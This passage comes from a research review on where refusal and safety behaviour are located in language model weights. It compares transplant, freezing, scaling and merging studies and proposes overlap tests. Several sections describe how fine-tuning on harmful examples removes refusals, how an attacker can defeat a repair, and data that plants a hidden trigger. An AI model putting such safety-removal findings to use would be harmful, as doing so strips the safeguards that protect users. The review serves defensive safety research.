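Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. That may be too harsh, because their measure falls quickly as the number of selections grows. Suppose each of n selections shares a fraction c of its weights with all the others, and the rest of its weights appear in no other selection. The overlap is then

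c / (c + n(1 − c))

With ten selections and c = 0.8, the overlap is 0.8/2.8 ≈ 0.29, so the lowest figure in the table's first row could come from ten selections that share as much as 80% of their weights. An overlap of 0.17 could come from selections that share up to about 67%. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none.

The ten selections could share a stable core of safety weights and differ only in the rest, or they could agree much less. Reporting how many weights appear in nine, eight or seven of the selections would distinguish the two. Either way, the fall in the right-hand column is a problem for the idea of separate safety weights, because the weights that seem to serve only safety change most with the data.

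Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, pruned whole layers to identify what they also call safety layers, then edited the model to resist jailbreaks better. Removing a whole layer is a strong test of whether the model needs it for safety, but a poor test of whether the layer is specific to safety, because later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

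### Late blocks predict the response best

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found the clearest safety signals late in the network. They gave three chat models 7,745 questions about risky uses of technology, in eight languages, and had language models judge whether each response was harmful. They then looked for activations that predicted those judgments.

To make the activations easier to interpret, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a block's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. For every block, Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured how much each feature revealed about the verdict, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then found the blocks where the most informative features were strongest:

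| Model | Blocks | Harmful response, English | Safe response, English | Range over eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 19 | 23 | 14–31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 21 | 25 | 21–27 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 42 | 40 | 38 | 28–40 |

In Qwen and Gemma, every peak lay in the last third of the network. Llama had three exceptions out of 16, including the English peak at block 19. The first third of each model revealed almost nothing about the coming response.

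A late peak is expected wherever in the network the decision is made. The activations at the last token of the prompt determine the first word of the answer, and by the final blocks they largely encode that word, so activations that lead to "I can't" are easy to distinguish from those that lead to "Here". Information from an early block can also stay in the activations until the end, so a peak at block 25 is compatible with a decision at block 12.

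The lack of signal in the early blocks may partly reflect the choice of questions. All of them were potentially harmful, so the features had to predict whether the model would comply, not whether the request was dangerous. A block that recognises danger equally well in every question would not help predict which ones the model would answer.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also changed some of the features while the models were writing. Strengthening the safe-response features at block 18 of Llama, where they peaked for German, lowered its rate of harmful responses in German by 12 points. The features at that block therefore affect how safely the model responds, rather than being by-products.

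The effect also appeared outside the peaks. Another experiment replaced features for Vietnamese prompts at block 19, which was chosen at random and is not a Vietnamese peak in any of the models. Harmful responses fell by two to six points. The experiments do not compare the same change at early, middle and late blocks, so they cannot show that late blocks have the most influence.

### Putting old weights back, block by block

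*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, a merging study, provides evidence that safety is spread across the network. Putting base weights back into most blocks made a merged model less safe. This tests whether blocks are necessary for safety, with the advantage that the rest of a working model stays unchanged.

The loss of safety varied with depth. Restoring some blocks made little difference, restoring others reduced safety noticeably more, and restoring a few improved it slightly. The pattern was similar on all three benchmarks, so the blocks probably differ in how much they affect safety, though none accounts for the whole effect.

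The merging method partly determines this result. It selects weights separately in each layer, typically 5–15% of them, so every block receives new weights and could show an effect. If a merge changed only ten blocks, the same test could not find an effect in any other block. The experiment also measures only where this merge improved safety, so it could miss any effects of the base model's own safety training elsewhere.

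### Why the answers differ

The table lists the results by model. "Sensitivity" means that researchers made a block's weights larger and smaller without removing or replacing them.

| Model | Method | Kind of test | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B (Qwen design) | Copying MLP weights | Sufficiency | Blocks 8–11, by a small margin |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama design) | Copying MLP weights | Sufficiency | Blocks 8–11, by one refusal or a tie |
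| saferlhf_ultra_sft (Llama design) | Leaving one MLP group out | Necessity | Blocks 20–23 and 24–27 both needed; 8–11 not tested |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Scaling one block | Sensitivity | Block 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scaling one block | Sensitivity | Block 18 |
| Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and Phi-3 | Comparing activations, then scaling | Readability and sensitivity | Middle blocks, but a second group could not repeat it |
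| Llama-2 chat models | Scoring individual weights | Necessity | About 3% of weights, chosen from every module |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting English responses | Readability | Blocks 19 and 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Predicting English responses | Readability | Blocks 21 and 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Predicting English responses | Readability | Blocks 38 and 40 |
| A merged model | Restoring base weights | Necessity | Most blocks, unevenly |

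Many of these results could be true of the same network. Imagine a model in which block 10 recognises harmful requests and block 20 turns that recognition into a refusal. The model learned to recognise harm in pretraining, and safety training changed only block 20. Each experiment would then give a different picture:

| Experiment | Block 10 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the block into an unaligned twin | No change | Refusals appear |
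| Put the twin's weights back into the safe model | No change | Refusals disappear |
| Remove the block from the safe model | Refusals disappear | Refusals disappear |
| Read from the activations whether a request is harmful | Possible | Still possible |

Copying weights would locate safety in block 20. Reading activations would locate it in block 10, where the signal first appears, or in a later block if the signal grows stronger there. Removing blocks would identify both block 10 and block 20.

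If safety training had changed both blocks in the example, copying either one alone would do nothing, but leaving either one out would stop the refusals. Blocks 20–23 and 24–27 in the Llama pair behaved somewhat like this. If two blocks could each produce refusals independently, copying either one would be enough, and removing either one would not stop the refusals. Any test that removes one block at a time would therefore fail to identify these blocks as important.

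Some evidence suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate in trained models. When Choudhary and colleagues merged their jailbreak-refusing model with the one that grades medical prompts, all four merging methods preserved most of the refusals but very little of the grading accuracy. A model can therefore keep refusing after it has lost the ability to report how harmful a request is. It may still recognise the harm internally, since the refusal training could have affected only how it answers.

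The order of the stages may also vary between models. In most languages, the features that predict a harmful response peaked before those that predict a safe one in Llama and Qwen, but after them in Gemma. A finding about the depth of one stage in Llama may therefore not apply to Gemma, even if depth is measured as a fraction of the total number of blocks.

For the two designs that several groups studied, the locations follow a consistent order. In the Llama design, copying weights points to blocks 8–11, scaling to block 13, and prediction in English to blocks 19 and 23. In the Qwen design, the same tests point to blocks 8–11, block 18, and blocks 21 and 25. This order would fit a process in which safety training mainly changes how earlier blocks respond to a request, and later blocks turn the result into words. The support is weak because the prediction peaks would probably come late anyway,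 the lead of blocks 8–11 is small, and the models within each design had different training.

Running all the tests on one model with the same harmful requests would remove most of these differences. The most useful test to add would be putting unaligned MLP weights back into the safe model four blocks at a time. If blocks 8–11 are the main site of refusal, putting the unaligned weights back there should reduce refusals more than doing so in any other group.

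## Do the selected layers match the located ones?

No published study appears to compare the modules a merging rule selected with the places where an independent experiment located safety in the same model. Existing results suggest that a close match is unlikely and that a repair can work without one.

### What is known about the selected modules

Djuhera and colleagues report how many modules SafeMERGE merged in each model, but not which ones. Hsu and colleagues plot the score of every module in Llama-2 after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and mark the repaired ones in red, but they don't list them. Both groups have released their code, and both methods identify the modules to change every time they run, so publishing the lists would take little effort.

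*Safe Pruning LoRA* roughly describes the cosine test as selecting mainly from the first and last blocks. Transplants and scaling tests point instead to blocks between about 30% and 65% of the way through the network. If this pattern holds generally, a small selection would mostly miss that region. SafeMERGE's larger selections would be less likely to miss it, because 28 modules are in at least 14 of Llama-2's 32 blocks.

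*Panacea* (2025) comes closest to making this comparison, though it uses a different kind of repair, adding small weight changes to the fine-tuned model that are optimized to raise its loss on harmful answers. The total size of these changes was largest in the early blocks of Llama-2-7B, in the middle and last blocks of Gemma-2-9B, and in the last blocks of Qwen2-7B. The paper notes that the Llama-2 pattern agrees with several earlier studies, but it does not calculate an overlap. Such agreement is easy to find because earlier studies point to many different depths. The pattern also differed between the three models, so a fair comparison needs the selected and located layers to come from the same model.

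### Attention adapters and MLP refusals

Djuhera and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both put adapters only on query and value modules, so they could select only attention modules. The transplants by Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights carry most of the refusals. The selected modules therefore cannot overlap with the located MLP modules, although the two could lie at the same depth.

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on school maths made it much less safe, and SafeMERGE restored most of the lost safety, although neither changed any MLP weights. If refusal in Llama-2 depends on the MLP as much as it does in the models Zong and colleagues studied, both the damage and the repair were changes outside the modules that matter most for refusal. This is possible because attention supplies part of the MLP's input.

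Similar evidence comes from other models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made four models stop refusing by training only their attention modules on harmful examples.

Some localizations do point to attention. Li, Su and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which disabling a single attention head raised the rate of harmful responses sixteenfold. A head is a slice of the attention modules that works independently of the others. But each query module in Llama-2-7B contains the weights of 32 heads, so a selected module could include the important head by accident while the module's score depended mostly on the other 31.

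Classifying activations narrows down the layers even less. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads. For more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. These heads must span at least 17 of the 32 blocks, so almost any sizeable selection of layers would overlap with them. The heads that predicted best were also not especially important for refusal, since removing them damaged safety less, for the same drop in general ability, than removing weights chosen by their effect on the model's loss.

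### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose a model has N modules open to selection, a rule selects n of them, and a localization names K. If the rule chose at random, the probability of exactly x shared modules would be

P(x) = choose(K, x) × choose(N − K, n − x) / choose(N, n)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The expected overlap is nK/N.

A localization to blocks 8–11 covers four query modules and four value modules, or eight of the 64 modules with adapters in a 32-block model. SafeMERGE selected 28 modules in Llama-2, and a random selection of that size would include 3.5 of the eight on average. It would include six or more about 6% of the time and seven or more about 1% of the time, so an overlap of six would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

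The table applies the same calculation to other selections, again with eight located modules.

| Selection | Modules selected | Expected overlap | Smallest overlap with a probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2, 10% harmful data | 7 of 64 | 0.9 | 3 (3.6%) |
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2, 30% harmful data | 18 of 64 | 2.3 | 5 (3.4%) |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-2 | 28 of 64 | 3.5 | 7 (1.0%) |
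| Safe LoRA, Llama-2, 50% harmful data | 34 of 64 | 4.3 | 7 (4.1%) |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen models | 34 of 56 | 4.9 | 8 (1.3%) |

For the Qwen models, only a perfect match would count as evidence. The seven modules that Hsu and colleagues marked in red allow a much better test, since an overlap of three modules would already be unusual. A localization that includes most of the network, like the one in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, cannot be tested this way, because every selection would overlap with it.

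Counting blocks instead of modules makes chance matches more common. A random choice of 28 modules includes modules from 22 of the 32 blocks on average, and it includes at least one module from each of blocks 8–11 about 21% of the time, so finding that the method selected modules in every safety block would be weak evidence of a match.

The formula also assumes that every module is equally likely to be selected, which is probably wrong. The spectrum of V may give query modules lower scores than value modules, regardless of how fine-tuning changed the weights. If all 28 selected modules were query modules, the overlap with blocks 8–11 could not exceed four, even if the selection included all four blocks. The calculation should therefore treat the two types separately.

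Neighbouring blocks may also have similar scores, so the selected modules may come in runs. To allow for this, one could slide the whole pattern of selected modules along the network one block at a time, wrapping around at the end, and count the overlap at each position. With 32 positions, the lowest probability this test can give is 1/32, or about 3%.

Researchers would also have to choose which localization to test before looking at the selected modules. With four independent localizations to choose from, at least one would pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance 19% of the time.

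The localizations are not fully reproducible, which limits how well anything could match them. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with NLSR, a repair method that locates safety weights inside the two factors of a safety-trained adapter. Across ten safety datasets, the overlap between the located weights was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Mistral-7B, where 1 would mean ten identical sets. The same update can be split into factors in many ways, so adapters with low overlap may still have done the same thing. But the low overlap makes the exact positions of these weights a poor standard for judging another method.

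The located weights also depend on the kind of data used to find them. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li, Su and colleagues located rows and columns of weights that seemed to serve only safety, starting with one dataset and adding others one at a time. Adding the last dataset reduced the overlap in located weights by 3.3% when it resembled most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source. An overlap study should therefore use several kinds of harmful request to locate safety modules and keep only the modules that appear repeatedly.

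### Does protecting the located region protect safety?

The selected layers should match the located ones if fine-tuning damages safety by changing the region that normally produces refusals. Researchers can test this by keeping that region's weights fixed ("freezing" it) during fine-tuning. If the damage depends on changes there, the model should stay safe.

Results conflict. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing a run of middle blocks helped. According to Lee and colleagues, freezing these blocks largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed, in tests with both ordinary instruction data and data that plants a hidden trigger. Li, Su and colleagues cite a second study in which freezing individual rows and columns of weights also preserved safety.

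Wei and colleagues found the opposite. They ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by importance for safety, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
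| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights helped after 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 94% and 89% could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues did not freeze randomly chosen weights for comparison, so the benefit after 10 examples may come from training fewer weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

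Differences in which weights were frozen may explain part of the conflict. When a whole block is frozen, its output for a given input stays the same. Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered across every matrix and left at least a third of the weights trainable, so fine-tuning could still change the output of every block.

### When the attack moves elsewhere

Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough freezing test, with six chat models from four families. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removed nearly all refusals. To find where refusal could be restored, they ran the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text. They replaced the damaged model's activations after one chosen block with the original's, for the prompt and every word of the answer. The later blocks then received the original activations as input but still had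 their damaged weights.

As the chosen block moved deeper, refusals jumped at a particular depth rather than returning gradually. That depth was a little past the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-14B. Scaling tests on related models found the most sensitive blocks at roughly the same depths.

Lee and colleagues then froze every block up to that depth and repeated the attack. As a control, they froze the same number of blocks at the other end of the network. They also tested the middle blocks that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified in four models. The table gives percentages for AdvBench requests, with ranges over three training runs. Before the attack, these models refused at least 92% of the requests.

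| Model | Located blocks | Refused: nothing frozen | Refused: located blocks frozen | Refused: other blocks frozen | Unsafe: nothing frozen | Unsafe: located blocks frozen | Unsafe: other blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0–1 | 0 | 2–7 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
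| Llama-2-7B-Chat (published safety layers) | 6–14 of 32 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 | 63–97 | 81–90 | 81–86 |

Freezing the located blocks did not preserve refusals in any of the six models. Freezing the published safety layers worked no better than freezing the same number of blocks elsewhere. These results don't contradict that method's original success, because its tests did not train the model directly on harmful answers.

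In the right half of the table, Llama Guard, the judge, marked fewer responses unsafe in all six models when the blocks up to the located depth were frozen. Freezing blocks at the other end had almost no such effect. Many of the additional safe responses were not refusals, but two-thirds of these non-refusals contained a legal or ethical warning. The position of the frozen blocks therefore made some difference to safety as measured by Llama Guard. This matters for SafeMERGE, which uses the same judge.

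However, the control compares early blocks with late ones, and the two sets overlap. In Llama-3.1, the first 18 and the last 18 of the 32 blocks both include blocks 14–17, so those blocks are frozen in both conditions. Fine-tuning the early blocks also affects every block above them, so it may do more harm regardless of where safety is located. A better control would freeze different sets of blocks at a similar depth.

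After the attack on the partly frozen Llama-3.1, Lee and colleagues found that the depth at which refusals return had moved from block 15 to blocks 27–28. Some of this move was unavoidable, because the frozen blocks were identical in both models and replacing their activations changed nothing. The depth therefore had to move at least to block 18, the first one free to change, but it went about ten blocks further. Where a model can be repaired thus depends on where fine-tuning was able to change it. In all six models, the depth at which refusals return was also greater after 100 harmful examples than after the smallest number that removed refusals.

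Freezing worked better against mild damage. In Llama-3.1, it preserved refusals after training on 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When harmful examples made up 5% of ordinary training data, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8–14% of harmful requests. SafeMERGE is designed for accidental damage, which is closer to the mild cases, so the located region may matter more for SafeMERGE than the results with 100 harmful examples suggest. But Lee and colleagues had to freeze more than half of the network to get this protection, so their result does not support protecting only a handful of modules.

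The damaged models could still recognise harmful requests. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. It scored between 0.75 and 0.995 in 72 tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Three pretrained models with no safety training scored almost as well as their chat versions. An experiment that locates safety by reading activations could therefore find a signal that pretraining created and fine-tuning left largely intact. A good repair would not need to select the blocks where that signal appears.

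### Theory and knowledge editing

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why avoiding a located region might fail. It defines alignment-sensitive directions as those in which changing the weights reduces safety. Training on an unrelated task such as maths starts out almost at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the loss surface bends the path of training towards them. In the paper's model of early training, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grew at exactly that rate, training for twice as long would do 16 times as much damage.

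The theory also conflicts with the cosine test, which treats updates along V's strongest directions as safe. If those are the sensitive directions, the test would tend not to select the most damaged modules, and its selection would overlap with a good localization of the damage less than expected by chance. With 28 of 64 modules selected and eight located, the probability of no overlap by chance is 0.7%, and the probability of at most one shared module is 6%. An overlap study should therefore test for both unusually high and unusually low overlap.

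Research on editing facts gives another reason not to expect a match. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. Researchers garble part of the prompt, restore the normal activations at one layer, and see whether the correct answer returns. According to Lee and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer identified by causal tracing is not the best one to edit. An edit only has to change the final answer, and it can do that before or after the point where the model retrieves the fact. The same could be true of a donor update, which only has to make the model refuse. But facts and refusals may work differently, and editing a fact replaces information, whereas SafeMERGE restores a behaviour the model recently had.

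Some repairs work without choosing a location. After the short attention-only fine-tunes, Lee and colleagues restored refusals in all four models by removing the two strongest directions of the update. On Llama-3.1, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the method, and an attacker who spread the update over more directions defeated it. *Panacea* reports that even adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights can restore its safety, although the model then does worse at its task. The noise doesn't target any particular location, so its success doesn't show where safety is. Similarly, when a merge in 28 modules succeeds, their location may have little to do with it.

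### An experiment that would test the match

A direct test would need new adapters that let fine-tuning change the MLP, because otherwise the selection cannot match an MLP localization. Putting adapters on all seven modules of each block gives a 32-block model 224 modules to choose from, of which 28 are in blocks 8–11. If the cosine test selected 28 modules, the overlap expected by chance would again be 3.5, but the probability of sharing at least seven of a possible 28 would be only 4%. With adapters on only the query and value modules, an overlap that unlikely would require seven of a possible eight.

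The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Locate safety in the aligned model by putting unaligned weights back into a few modules at a time and counting the refusals lost. Use different harmful requests from those in the final test, and fix the list of located modules before fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model on several harmless tasks, and train a donor with the same kind of adapters.
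3. Compute ρ for every module, and publish all the scores along with the list of selected modules.
4. Correct each score for the effect of V.
5. Merge the same donor, at the same α, into several selections of equal size, and measure harmfulness and task skill for each.

For the fourth step, one could generate a few hundred random rank-8 updates for each module and compute their scores. The corrected score would be

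z = (ρ − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random scores. A strongly negative z means that the fine-tune scored lower than V's spectrum alone would predict. Random updates may be too easy a comparison, because different fine-tunes of the same model share some directions. Adapters trained on unrelated text would be a stricter one.

The selections in the fifth step should include:

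- the modules with the lowest ρ;
- the modules with the lowest z;
- the modules named by the localization;
- random modules, drawn several times;
- random modules with the same spread over depth as the lowest-ρ selection.

The selections should all contain the same number of query modules, the same number of value modules and so on, because an MLP module in Llama-2 has about 2.7 times as many weights as an attention module. Without this rule, selections with the same total number of modules could receive very different numbers of donor weights. The rule would need a separate cut-off for each type of module, because low scores may be more common in some types than in others.

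The results could separate explanations that current evidence cannot:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All selections work equally well | The amount of donor matters, but its location does not |
| Depth-matched random modules work as well as low-ρ modules, and both beat other random ones | Only depth matters |
| Low-ρ modules work best and overlap with the localization | The test finds modules that safety depends on |
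| Low-ρ modules work best but do not overlap | The test finds good places for repair, not the normal source of refusals |
| Low-z modules work better than low-ρ modules | V's spectrum was hiding useful information about the fine-tune |
| Located modules work best | Localization is a better guide than the cosine test |

One fine-tune would not be enough, because the standard error of a comparison on DirectHarm would be about two points. Averaging over 20 fine-tunes, the number Djuhera and colleagues repaired, would reduce it to about half a point if the errors were independent.

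Comparing the selected layers with the located ones is also useful only if the repair works in the chosen setting. In *Panacea*'s tests on three chat models, Safe LoRA did not lower the average harmfulness rate, which was 43.5% after fine-tuning and 44.5% after Safe LoRA. We could therefore learn nothing about successful repair from whether the modules selected in those runs match the located ones.

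Researchers could also run a smaller experiment without a donor. They could fine-tune Llama-3.1 on school maths with adapters in every block except 8–11, then repeat the training several times, leaving out a different group of four blocks each time. If the damage from harmless fine-tuning occurs in blocks 8–11, harmfulness should rise least when those blocks are left out.
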